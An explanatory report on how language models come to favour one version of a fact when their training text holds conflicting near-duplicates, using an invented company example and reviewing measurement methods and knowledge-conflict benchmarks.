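# How conflicting near-duplicate documents shape what language models believe

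## What happens when training text holds several versions of one fact?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, the training corpus, adjusting the program until it predicts that writing well. Most of the corpus usually comes from the web, where pages contradict one another. For example, an encyclopedia article from 2019 and its 2024 revision may be identical except for the name of a company's chief executive. If the corpus contains both versions, a user who asks the trained model who runs the company usually gets a single name.

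### Recall without a source

Language models are trained to predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights so that the model would give that token a slightly higher probability next time. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's output. The procedure treats every statement as text to predict, whether it is true, outdated or retracted.

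A trained model keeps no index of the documents it was trained on. When someone asks who runs a company and supplies no document, the model has to answer from its weights. Researchers call what a model can produce this way its parametric knowledge, and producing it is also called recall.

Training corpora are far too large for anyone to reconcile conflicting documents by hand. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, reports a main training mix of 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion tokens for a newer model.

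### Where the versions come from

A version is one of several incompatible values that documents give for the same fact. Many versions arise because facts change. When a company changes its chief executive, editors update the article about it, but crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, may have saved the article both before and after the update. Mirror sites copy an encyclopedia and then don't update the copy for years. Newspapers reprint the same agency story, and a correction may reach only some of them. Other versions come from typing mistakes, or from researchers who post a draft with one figure and publish the paper with another. Some of these versions were true when written and others never were, but the training procedure treats both alike.

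Such disagreement is common. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Liu and colleagues that 25% of the unambiguous factual questions they put to Google returned conflicting evidence. Some conflicts are only apparent. One page calls George Washington a president and another calls George Washington a jazz trombonist, and both are right because two men had that name.

An exact copy of a text matches it character for character. A near-duplicate shares most but not all of the wording, and a paraphrase makes the same statement in other words. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an earlier open corpus, traces copies to repeated crawls of the same web address and to news articles that appear in several online newspapers. The *Olmo 3* developers started deduplication with 38.7 billion web documents and found that 67% were surplus exact copies. Of the remainder, 23% were surplus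 near-duplicates.

Unlike exact copies, near-duplicates can disagree about a fact, and the disagreement may be the only difference between them. Paraphrases also matter because a model needs enough variation in wording to acquire a fact as knowledge and not just memorize a string, according to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). Sixty copies of a sentence and sixty rewordings of it both give a model sixty exposures (occasions in training when it processes a statement of the fact), but the two sets may have different effects.

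### One hundred pages about a company

Suppose a corpus holds 100 near-duplicate pages about an invented company, Tarnbrook Pumps. Each page includes the words "The chief executive of Tarnbrook Pumps is", followed by a name. Sixty pages name Ruth Marsh, who has since left. Thirty name her successor, Owen Tait. Ten misprint Marsh's name as "Ruth March". The pages are otherwise identical, and the model trains on each equally often.

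The standard measure of error in training is cross-entropy loss. On a single page it equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the name printed there, in units called nats. A model that gives Marsh a probability of 0.6 incurs 0.51 nats on every Marsh page. As the probability of the printed name approaches zero, the loss grows without limit. The average over the 100 pages is

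$$L = -(0.6 \ln p_{\text{Marsh}} + 0.3 \ln p_{\text{Tait}} + 0.1 \ln p_{\text{March}})$$

The three probabilities can sum to at most 1, so once they do, raising one means lowering another. Adding a tiny probability ε to Marsh lowers the loss by 0.6ε/p(Marsh), and taking it from Tait raises the loss by 0.3ε/p(Tait). At the minimum, no such transfer lowers the loss, so 0.6/p(Marsh), 0.3/p(Tait) and 0.1/p(March) must be equal. Only the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 satisfy that condition and sum to 1. Each version therefore gets a probability equal to its share of the training statements, which is called frequency matching.

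| Probability of Marsh / Tait / March | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.90 |
| one third each | 1.10 |
| 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 1.26 |
| 0.05 / 0.9 / 0.05 | 2.13 |

In the bottom row, a model that gives Tait a 90% probability has more than twice the loss of one that reproduces the proportions in its corpus, even though Tait is the right answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same point about text in general. They say that the optimal base model has the same distribution as its training text. (A base model is the product of this first stage of training, before developers tune it into an assistant.) They also explain that ordinary training should move a model toward this match, because if scaling a group of probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, the model is not yet at a minimum and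 further training should make the change. They add that large corpora contain many factual errors, which base models may replicate.

A real model predicts a name in steps. It would give "Ruth" a probability of 0.7 and then, after "Ruth", give "Marsh" a probability of 6/7, so the probability of the full name is again 0.6.

The answer a user sees depends on how the software chooses from the model's probabilities. If it always picks the most likely name, it returns Marsh every time. If it samples names at random in proportion to their probabilities, it returns Marsh 60% of the time, Tait 30% and the misprint 10%. Many systems sample at a lower "temperature", a setting that makes the most likely option even more likely. If each name were a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would raise Marsh from 60% to 78% and lower Tait from 30% to 20%. The answers can therefore be nearly unanimous even when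 the corpus is split 60 to 40.

Experiments show that small trained models do match frequencies, as the formula predicts. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. A model that matches frequencies should give the correct solution half of the probability that the two solutions share. On training problems whose two solutions had equal length, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct one 49.3%. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights stayed within one percentage point of 50% on problems outside the training set.

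### Where the baseline breaks down

The derivation assumes that a model has enough capacity to set each probability to the value that minimizes the loss, but small models may not. To test this, Krestnikov trained some models on correct solutions only, then compared the probability of the right answer with those of the wrong answers that a false rule could have produced, 18 candidates in all. The model with 86 million weights put 99.7% of the probability on the right answer. A model with 3.5 million weights put only 64.1% there and the rest on wrong answers that never appeared in its training text. In the Tarnbrook example, a similar model would give about a third of its probability to names that appear on none of the 100 pages.

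It also assumes shuffled data. The average loss ignores the order of the pages, but training takes them in sequence. If all thirty Tait pages came at the end, the last changes to the weights would all favor Tait. Developers do not shuffle all their data together. The *Olmo 3* models, for instance, were trained in stages on different data. *The Future of Facts* (2026) tested an extreme case. Partway through training, the researchers rewrote every statement of an invented fact to give a new answer. The model then effectively stopped generating the old answer, however often that answer had appeared earlier in training.

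The derivation also assumes that nothing else in the text separates the versions. Suppose that 25 of the 30 Tait pages open with "2024", along with 5 of the 60 Marsh pages and none of the misprinted ones. A model that learns this pattern can give Tait a probability of 83% after "2024" and Marsh 79% otherwise, which lowers its average loss from 0.90 to 0.59 nats. The model still matches frequencies, but separately for each kind of page, so its answer depends on which kind a question resembles. Krestnikov tested a related clue. In a model with 474 million weights, the correct solution's share was 54.9% when the wrong answers were random. It dropped to 43.4% when a digit in the problem determined which wrong answer the corpus gave, although right and wrong solutions were still equally common. Krestnikov leaves open whether the drop reflects a shift toward the false answers or only lower confidence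 in the correct one.

Chat assistants may behave differently, because their developers train them further after the base stage. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared how often the most common answer came up with how often it was correct. The two figures agreed well for base models that answered directly, across model families from 0.5 to 70 billion weights. The agreement broke down after instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward preferred answers, and also when models reasoned step by step before answering. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart showing the same loss of calibration in GPT-4 after reinforcement learning. This evidence is indirect, because it compares confidence with accuracy over many questions, not with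 how often each version of a fact appears in the training text. It is still reason enough not to expect a commercial chatbot to split its answers 60/30/10.

### Three meanings of "recent"

The common advice that a model should favor recent information is ambiguous, because a document has at least three dates: when its author wrote it, when a crawler collected it, and when the model was trained on it. Which of two documents is more recent can depend on which date is used.

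Suppose a mirror site has carried a page naming Marsh since 2019. A crawler collects the page again in 2024, and the shuffle happens to put it in the last hours of training. The page is then recent by crawl date and training order, but its text is five years old. A 2024 press release about Tait might appear in the first hour. Published corpora have the same mismatch. The *Olmo 3* web pages run to the end of December 2024, but its separate copy of Wikipedia stops at March 2023. *Dated Data* (2024) documents that a 2023 web crawl can contain Wikipedia text from 2016.

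Training order affects the model directly, through the sequence of changes to its weights. The other two dates affect it only if the text states them, the wording reveals them, or the developers use them to select or sort documents.

### Conflict in the weights and conflict with the prompt

The Tarnbrook pages produce an intra-memory conflict, a term *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses when the competing versions are all stored in the model. The survey distinguishes this from a context-memory conflict, in which something in the prompt contradicts what the model has stored. A user who pastes in the press release about Tait and asks who runs the company creates a context-memory conflict. Liu and Roth give a real example, in which a document names Matt Garman as chief executive of Amazon Web Services but the model's stored answer is Andy Jassy. The user can see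 and change the document in the prompt, but can't see any of the competing versions in an intra-memory conflict.

Researchers have studied the visible kind far more than the internal kind. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) knew of only two notable earlier studies of the internal kind. In a set-up close to the Tarnbrook case, they wrote a pair of biographies for each of 1,000 invented people and trained models on both. The two biographies agreed on every attribute except one, such as the university the person attended.

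Xu and colleagues define intra-memory conflict as a model giving different answers to similar questions, and they count random sampling among its causes. For near-duplicates, it works better to define the conflict more narrowly, as two or more versions of a fact stored in one model's weights. A model can store both Tait and Marsh but answer "Marsh" every time, so its answers don't reveal the conflict. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports cases like this, in which a model gives an outdated answer by default although the researchers can elicit the newer one.

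### What it means for a model to "believe" a version

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses "believe" to mean that a model behaves as if it believes something. This report uses the word in the same sense and makes no claim about inner experience. More exactly, a model believes the version of a fact that it gives the most probability and uses across differently worded questions.

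*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether models have degrees of belief. The study gave models 16 different prompts about each of several hundred cases, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. It checked whether one hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict responses that had been held back. For highly capable models, this number ranked the held-back responses correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable.

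Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Believe It or Not*. They ask whether a model uses a fact in loosely related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembles that for things it learned in ordinary training. A model can meet one of these criteria and fail another. One of their models, trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, applied the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to critique a text.

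The choice of question matters just as much when versions conflict. In the *Future of Facts* experiment, the model generated only the new answer after the switch, but when asked to verify each answer separately, it accepted both the old answer and the new one. A Tarnbrook model in that state would write "Owen Tait" when asked who the chief executive is, but would also agree that the chief executive is Ruth Marsh.

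## How do researchers test which version a model holds?

Researchers infer which versions of a fact a model holds from its output, because nobody can read them directly off the model's weights. They either ask a question and record what the model writes, or supply several answers and record how much probability the model gives each one. Suppose a base model has learned the Tarnbrook pages and gives Ruth Marsh 60% of the probability, Owen Tait 30% and the misprint "Ruth March" 10%. Depending on the method, this model appears to hold one, two or three versions, and Tait can score higher or lower than Marsh.

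### Generated answers

The simplest test is to have the model answer and compare its text with a reference answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) had 31 models write up to ten tokens each, always taking the most likely next token, and searched the text for the expected answer. This test returns Marsh every time on the Tarnbrook model, as it would on a model split 99 to 1 in Marsh's favor.

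Drawing several answers at random recovers some of the detail, but a small sample can easily miss a minority version. A version with a 10% probability fails to appear in ten draws about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). A low temperature makes this worse. If each name is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the misprint's probability from 10% to about 2%, and it then fails to appear in ten draws 80% of the time.

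The matching rule can also fail to separate versions. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeds 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Ruth March" shares one of its two words with "Ruth Marsh" and scores 0.5, so the misprint would count as correct. Such a rule can distinguish Paris from Rome, but it is too coarse for near-duplicate documents, which often differ by one word or one digit.

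### Supplied answers

Researchers can also write out each candidate answer and compute its probability given the question. They multiply the probabilities of its tokens or, equivalently, add their logarithms. The result can reveal versions that the model would almost never generate. *Dated Data* applies the same idea to whole dated versions of an encyclopedia article. This approach requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide.

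Fouilhé and colleagues compared the two methods on prompts that stated a false capital city and then asked for the capital. The methods agreed closely on how often each model gave the capital it had memorised, with a correlation of about 0.98. They agreed less on how often the model repeated the false capital from the prompt (0.73). The main reason is that a model writing freely sometimes gives a third answer, which the other method can't detect because it compares only two supplied answers.

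Some studies save effort by comparing only the first token of each answer. In the Tarnbrook model, this can't distinguish Ruth Marsh from Ruth March, because both answers start with "Ruth". Pham and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing names with distinct first tokens, and they compared complete answers for real facts.

Comparing the probabilities of complete answers favors shorter ones, whether or not they are true, because each additional token tends to lower the total. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 99%, has a total probability of about 90%. In Krestnikov's experiment with one consistent false rule, the false solutions were on average 0.58 tokens shorter than the correct ones. The smallest model gave the correct solutions 43.5% of the probability over all problems, but 46.7% where both solutions had the same length, so length accounted for about half of the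 model's apparent lean toward the false solutions.

A common remedy is length normalisation, which divides an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. This can cause the opposite mistake, favouring the longer answer when the model considers it less likely. Suppose that "Owen Tait" takes five tokens and that the last four are certain once the first has appeared. Its log-probability is ln 0.3, or −1.20, which is −0.24 per token. "Ruth Marsh" takes two tokens and has a log-probability of ln 0.6, or −0.51, which is −0.26 per token. The normalised score ranks Tait first, although the model gives Marsh twice as much probability. When versions differ in length, it is safer to follow Krestnikov, who uses the plain sum and then repeats the measurement on problems whose answers have equal length.

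### How widely the answers spread

Researchers can also measure how divided a model is between answers, without identifying which one it favors. The standard measure is entropy, which is the sum of each answer's probability multiplied by the negative logarithm of that probability. The Tarnbrook model has an entropy of 0.90 nats, while a model that always answered "Marsh" would have an entropy of zero.

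A model can give the same answer in different words, so researchers often use semantic entropy. They sample several answers, have a second model group those with the same meaning, and compute entropy over the groups. The grouping determines which answers count as the same version. If the second model treats "Ruth March" as another spelling of "Ruth Marsh", the Tarnbrook probabilities become 70% and 30%, and the entropy drops to 0.61 nats.

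Entropy doesn't show which answer is ahead, so a model that gave Tait 60% and Marsh 30% would have the same score. It also rises when a model lacks information. A model trained on no text about Tarnbrook that spreads its guesses evenly over ten names scores 2.30 nats, far more than the model with a real conflict.

A control model can help researchers tell whether a model is uncertain because its training documents conflict or because it never learned the fact. Pham and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on two conflicting biographies of each person, and a second copy on only one biography of each. They then converted the internal state at each layer into a prediction of the next token and measured the prediction's entropy. Entropy fell similarly in both copies until layer 40. In the last few layers, it kept falling toward 0 in the copy trained on single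 biographies but rose toward 1 in the copy trained on conflicting ones. Three other models showed the same pattern. The copies differed only in the contradictory biographies, so the extra entropy must come from them. Outside researchers have no such control copy for a model already on the market.

### The pairwise trap

In many studies, researchers compare each correct answer with one false answer to test whether a model favors correct answers. This test is misleading when the false answers take several forms.

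Suppose half of a corpus's statements about a fact are correct and half are false, and a model's probabilities match these frequencies. The correct answer gets a probability of 0.5. If there is only one false answer, it also gets 0.5, and comparing the two gives a tie. If the false statements are split evenly among five answers, each gets 0.1. The correct answer is then five times as probable as any false one, even though the corpus still contains as many false statements as correct ones.

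Krestnikov removes the distortion by counting all the false answers together:

$$\text{aggregate share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{false}_i)}$$

With one false answer the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and with five it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1) = 0.5.

| | One false answer (N = 1) | Five false answers (N = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
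| Probability of each false answer | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Correct answer's share against one false answer | 50% | 83% |
| Aggregate share | 50% | 50% |

The distortion is large. When Krestnikov raised the number of false rules behind the wrong solutions from one to two, the share of pairs in which small models scored the correct solution above a sampled wrong one rose from 47% to 79%, but the aggregate share stayed at about 48%. Pairwise comparison can also inflate a real effect. In another of these experiments, a larger model scored the correct solution higher in 87% of pairs but had an aggregate share of 59%.

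The neutral value for the aggregate share is 50% only when half of the statements are correct. Tait appears on 30 of the 100 Tarnbrook pages, so a model with no leaning either way should give Tait an aggregate share of 30%. The result of a pairwise test on the same model depends on which false version the researcher picks, because Tait beats the misprint three to one but loses to Marsh two to one.

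Pairwise wins are still meaningful. If five false answers have a probability of 0.1 each and the correct answer is more likely than any of them, a system that picks the most likely answer will return the correct one. But these wins don't show that the model favors the truth beyond what the proportions in its training text would predict.

A practical drawback of the aggregate share is that researchers must list every false answer. Krestnikov could do so because a program had generated the errors, with an average of 12 possible per problem. No such list exists for an open question about a chief executive. Conflicting near-duplicates are easier to handle, because researchers can search the corpus to find the versions its documents contain.

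### Facts that people keep editing

Benchmarks apply these scores to many facts at once. DynamicQA, the dataset of Marjanović and colleagues, aims at conflicts that arose naturally. It contains 5,689 questions of three kinds:

- 2,500 are static: the answer does not change.
- 2,495 are temporal: the answer may change over time, as with the holder of an office.
- 694 are disputable: the answer depends on viewpoint.

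The researchers could not search the training corpora of the models they tested, so they used edit histories as a stand-in. They labelled a fact temporal if editors had changed it more than once in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. To find disputable facts, they searched Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects for one-word replacements that another editor then reversed. They discarded cases that involved an anonymous editor, to exclude vandalism, and cases where both versions meant the same thing.

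Each question comes with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. For static and temporal facts, a second copy replaces the answer with a similar name. The two copies are in effect near-duplicates, but they appear in the prompt rather than the training data. Marjanović and colleagues asked three chat models, each with about 7 billion weights, the questions first without a passage and then with one.

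They used two measures of conflict. One is semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers. The other, the coherent persuasion score, is meant to capture how far a passage shifts the model's answers. The researchers sort the answers given without the passage into R groups and those given with it into U groups. They then average the divergence between every group of the first kind and every group of the second:

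$$CP = \frac{1}{RU} \sum_{i,\,j} D(a_i \,\|\, b_j)$$

Here a is the probability distribution of a group of answers given without the passage, and b is that of a group given with it. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If a model gives the same two groups of answers with and without the passage, the score is still above zero, because the formula also compares each group with the other one. A model that gives varied answers can therefore seem to have been persuaded by the passage even when it wasn't.

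A simpler count, which is easier to interpret, is how often a model that had not given the passage's answer on its own gave it after receiving the passage.

| Model | Static | Temporal | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Mistral | 70.5% | 51.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2 | 61.5% | 44.8% | 59.5% |

All three models adopted the passage's answer most often for static facts, which also had the highest persuasion score. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that facts with an internal conflict are harder to change through context. This would be a problem for systems that search for documents and add them to the prompt, since people use those systems largely for facts that change.

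The finding depends on whether the temporal facts were in conflict inside the models, and the evidence for that is weak. According to the abstract, changing facts show more internal conflict, but the entropy figures do not consistently support this. Llama-2 had slightly lower entropy on temporal facts than on static ones, while Qwen2 had higher. Among the temporal facts, Llama-2's entropy had practically no correlation with its persuasion score (0.003). The number of edits correlated more strongly with the score (−0.27), but still accounted for only about 7% of the variation.

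The sampling may be part of the cause. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) describes semantic entropy as a way to get diverse answers at a high temperature, but the released code draws ten answers at a temperature of 0.5. As the Tarnbrook arithmetic shows, those settings hide minority versions.

### What a second team could and could not reproduce

Dey and colleagues reran the DynamicQA experiments because Fierro and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion with their earlier benchmark, MULAN. Fierro's team found that changeable facts were easier to update through the prompt than stable ones.

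A rerun of DynamicQA on its original data and models reproduced its main result. Llama-2 adopted the passage's answer for 72.5% of static facts and 57.7% of temporal ones. The other two models showed a similar gap, as did three newer Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion weights. The rerun also confirmed that entropy was not consistently higher for temporal or disputable facts.

The team found one programming error in the original code. When scoring answers given without a passage, the code also compared them with the substitute name from the altered passage, even though the model had not seen that passage. Correcting the error raised Llama-2's accuracy from 13% to 23% on static facts and from 10% to 18% on temporal facts, so accuracy was still higher on static facts.

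Dey and colleagues then applied each benchmark's measure to the other's facts. MULAN's measure is how often a short instruction of the form "Imagine that..." changes an answer the model had memorised. By this measure, three of four models were harder to update on DynamicQA's temporal facts than on its static ones, and the fourth was about even. By DynamicQA's measures, MULAN's changeable facts were easier to update than its stable ones. Llama-2, for example, adopted the passage's answer for 79.5% of the changeable facts and 70.4% of the stable ones. In these models, the result depended more on the choice of facts than on the measure.

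The two datasets define change differently. MULAN selects kinds of facts that can change, such as who holds an office. DynamicQA uses the same kinds of facts for both groups and separates them by edit count, so a question about who directed a film can count as temporal. Of its 2,495 temporal facts, 1,369 have an edit count of two, the lowest that qualifies. Dey and colleagues point out that such edits may record corrections or synonyms. The difference matters for research on near-duplicates because, of the two, only a correction can leave incompatible versions in circulation.

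The 4-billion-weight Gemma model updated changeable MULAN facts more readily than stable ones (47% against 38%), but in the smaller and larger Gemma models the difference was less than one percentage point. Dey and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether supplying a document reliably resolves conflicts over changing facts.

### Planting the conflict

Researchers can avoid guessing what a corpus contains by adding the conflict themselves. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the largest collection of such conflicts in *CONFLICTBANK*. They took 2.86 million claims from Wikidata and replaced the answer in each with another of the same type. A language model then wrote passages supporting the original and altered claims, in the style of an encyclopedia, a book or a news report. Automatic filters removed refusals, passages that did not support their claim, and pairs that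 did not seem to conflict, leaving about 7.45 million claim-passage pairs and 553,117 questions.

The altered claims represent three causes of conflict. In the paper's example, the original claim is that the actress Anne Hathaway received a Primetime Emmy Award. The misinformation version is a news story in which she wins a Hugo Award for a science fiction novel. The temporal version dates the Hugo to April 2033, and the semantic version gives it to a different Anne Hathaway, a writer. One weakness is that none of the altered claims strictly contradicts the original, since one person can win both an Emmy and a Hugo.

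Su and colleagues continued training three existing models on the passages. They mixed original and conflicting passages at ratios of 2:1, 1:1 and 2:3, and trained a control on original passages alone. Each run lasted 4,500 steps and covered 1.06 billion tokens. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions that offered the original answer, the substitute and two other options. They counted the option whose letter had the highest probability as the model's answer. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the original answer.

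| Original : conflicting passages | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 (control) | 54.4% | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| 2:1 | 36.5% | 36.4% | 66.7% |
| 1:1 | 34.2% | 31.7% | 65.4% |
| 2:3 | 32.7% | 29.8% | 61.0% |

According to the paper's text, the rate at 2:1 fell by 41.5% in Llama-2-7B and 37.6% in Mistral. The Mistral figure is a relative fall, equal to a drop of 21.9 percentage points from a starting rate of 58.3%. Llama-2-7B is not among the three models in the chart. The chart instead includes Llama-3-8B, which fell by 17.9 points (a relative fall of 32.9%), and Qwen, which fell by only 4.2 points (5.9%). Because no model in the chart matches the 41.5% figure, the plotted values are safer to cite.

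All three models chose the original answer less often as the proportion of conflicting text rose. It is unclear how much of this decline reflects competition between versions, because every run had the same number of tokens and conflicting passages therefore replaced original ones. At 2:3, a model trained on about 60% less original text than the control did, and that alone could weaken its recall. The rate of original answers also does not show whether a model switched to the substitute answers or became confused. Mistral's rate, for example, was 29.8%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, and either explanation could account for it.

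ConflictBank's results also don't measure how a model responds to the proportions for a single fact. If every fact had two original passages for each conflicting one, a model that matched frequencies would still give the original answer the most probability, and this scoring method would record that answer every time. The observed rate in two models was far lower, at about 36%. However, the ratios describe the training mix as a whole, and a given fact may have had any balance of passages. ConflictBank shows that conflicting text can damage recall, but not how many copies of a version it takes for a model to favor that version.

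Su and colleagues repeated the test with the original passage in the prompt. Llama-3-8B and Qwen1.5-4B chose the original answer more than 99% of the time at every ratio, and Mistral did so at least 93% of the time. A benchmark that included the original passage in its prompts would therefore have revealed almost nothing of the conflict in these models' weights.

### What conflicts in the prompt can reveal

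Most benchmarks of knowledge conflict supply a document, usually one that contradicts the model's own answer. *ClashEval*, by Wu, Wu and Zou, uses more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and place names. The researchers altered the answer in the accompanying document, for instance by multiplying a dose by a number between 0.1 and 10. When GPT-4o was right on its own and the document was wrong, it followed the document 60.8% of the time. The Claude Opus model of that period did so 31.3% of the time.

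These rates describe how a model combines a document with its memory. Wu and colleagues also measured the probability that the model assigned to its own answer before it received the document, which reflects the weights more directly. When this probability was 10 percentage points higher, the model followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. The probability therefore gives some indication of how firmly a model holds its leading version. It does not show whether the model also holds a competing version, because if the leading answer has a probability of 60%, the other 40% could belong to one rival or be spread across dozens of stray guesses.

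If a conflict lowers the probability of the leading version, Wu and colleagues' finding implies that a document should more easily change a model's answers about conflicted facts. In DynamicQA, Marjanović and colleagues found the opposite. ConflictBank includes a small test in which the conflict is known to exist. Su and colleagues gave versions of Qwen1.5-4B two passages, first one supporting the original answer, then one supporting the substitute. The control model chose the substitute 77.5% of the time, and the models trained on conflicting text chose it 80.5% to 82.1% of the time. This slightly favors the view that conflict makes a model easier to sway, but the effect did not grow with the amount of conflicting text, and the evidence comes from a single small model.

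Other benchmarks remove memory from the test. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or organization. They measured how attributing the tables to different sources changed the probability of each answer, and they presented every pair in both orders because models tend to favor one position. Most models favored governments and newspapers over individuals and social media users, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference.

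Schuster and colleagues invented their subjects so that the models would have no stored version of the facts. Their results therefore concern how a trained model uses text in its prompt. They don't show whether models would also favor government pages or repeated ones when the conflict is in the training corpus, because that outcome depends on how training changes the weights.

The same limit applies to *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), which gave models documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters, written in styles ranging from an encyclopedia to fan fiction. The models could identify the more reliable sources when asked directly, but they often repeated claims from the unreliable ones. Researchers who ask a model which version it considers trustworthy may therefore not learn which version it will use.

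The wording of a prompt can matter more than any of these factors. Fouilhé and colleagues told models a false capital for a country, then prompted for the capital in five ways. Qwen3-14B gave the capital it had memorised 0% of the time after an ordinary question, but 95% of the time when the prompt instead continued "Of course, the capital of [country] is". A benchmark with only one of these wordings would have made the model appear either to ignore its memory or to rely on it almost completely.

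As a control, Fouilhé and colleagues also asked for the same facts without a false statement in the prompt, which tests more directly what the weights store. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights failed to give the correct author for any book in the test set, so when these models repeat a false author from the prompt, they are not overriding a stored fact. But models with at least 1.4 billion weights recalled 85% or more of the capital cities, so the false statements about capitals did conflict with stored facts.

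Even this control checks for only one correct answer, so it would miss an outdated version that the model also stores. Fouilhé and colleagues accept that conflicts inside a model may need different methods. For Tarnbrook Pumps, researchers could leave the documents out of the prompt, ask who the chief executive is in several wordings, and score all three candidate answers (Marsh, Tait and March) each time.

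## Does the version repeated most often win?

Under frequency matching, a model favors the version repeated most often, so a Tarnbrook model favors Ruth Marsh over Owen Tait. There is strong evidence that models recall a fact better when their training text repeats it more. But most of that evidence comes from facts with a single answer, so it only partly applies to conflicting versions.

### Recall rises with repetition

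In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights whose training corpus, Dolma, is open to search. They took 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris. They then tested copies of the model saved at different points in training. After about 1.7 trillion tokens, the probability of recalling a fact had a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of its document count. The correlation was already 0.95 after 125 billion tokens. After 209 billion, the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, and it improved little after that.

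The correlation is this high for groups of facts, but single facts are harder to predict. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the threshold, in number of documents, that best separated recalled facts from the rest. In English the best threshold was 108 documents, and it classified 82% of facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have been nearly as accurate. In Spanish the best threshold was 12 documents, and it was right only 60% of the time. The model also recalled some facts that were rare in other languages, mainly because it had learned them in English. Documents in one language can therefore support a version in another.

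Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, tested whether the pattern depends on the model's architecture. They trained four architectures, each in two sizes between 172 and 432 million weights, on the same English Wikipedia text. For each fact, they counted the sentences that name both the subject and the answer. The eight models chose the right answer from a list 79% to 89% of the time on facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, and 26% to 33% of the time on all other facts. Within each architecture, the larger model did better on the less frequent facts but not consistently on the most frequent ones.

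The study also fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer after x occurrences:

$$F(x) = 1 - \left(L_0 + \frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here L₀ is the error rate that remains however often a fact is repeated (fitted at zero), x₀ sets the starting point (fitted at 0.88), and α measures how much a model gains from each extra occurrence. The best model, a Llama design with 360 million weights, had an α of 0.120. For that model, the curve predicts 12% accuracy with no occurrences, 34% with ten, 49% with a hundred and 62% with a thousand. Each tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount, so the thousandth repetition adds far less than the tenth. The curve underestimates accuracy on the most frequent facts, 85% of which the model got right.

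A model can forget a fact even when its training text repeats it often. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked every mention of a person, place or thing in a copy of English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team". They trained models on this text and tested one, with a billion weights, every 20,000 training steps. They counted a fact as learned if the model began to answer a question about it correctly in the interval between two tests, and as forgotten if it stopped. The model forgot 5.2% of the facts whose subject and answer appeared together in more than 1,000 passages in an interval, and learned 8% of those whose subject and answer appeared together in one to ten.

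Models both learned and forgot frequent facts more often. They forgot more of them partly because a model can forget only what it has learned. Gottesman and colleagues suggest that wording also plays a role. Among facts with more than 1,000 shared passages, those the model got right had a larger proportion of passages that named both the subject and the answer, rather than using a pronoun or a description. They did not change the wording and retrain the model, so this is only a correlation.

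The number of passages that mention the subject and the answer together predicted recall better than how often either appears alone or how often people visit their Wikipedia pages. Repetition also made a stored answer harder to override. When the researchers put a false answer in the prompt, the model adopted it least often if the subject and the true answer had frequently appeared together in training. Fouilhé and colleagues report that these frequency effects vary from model to model.

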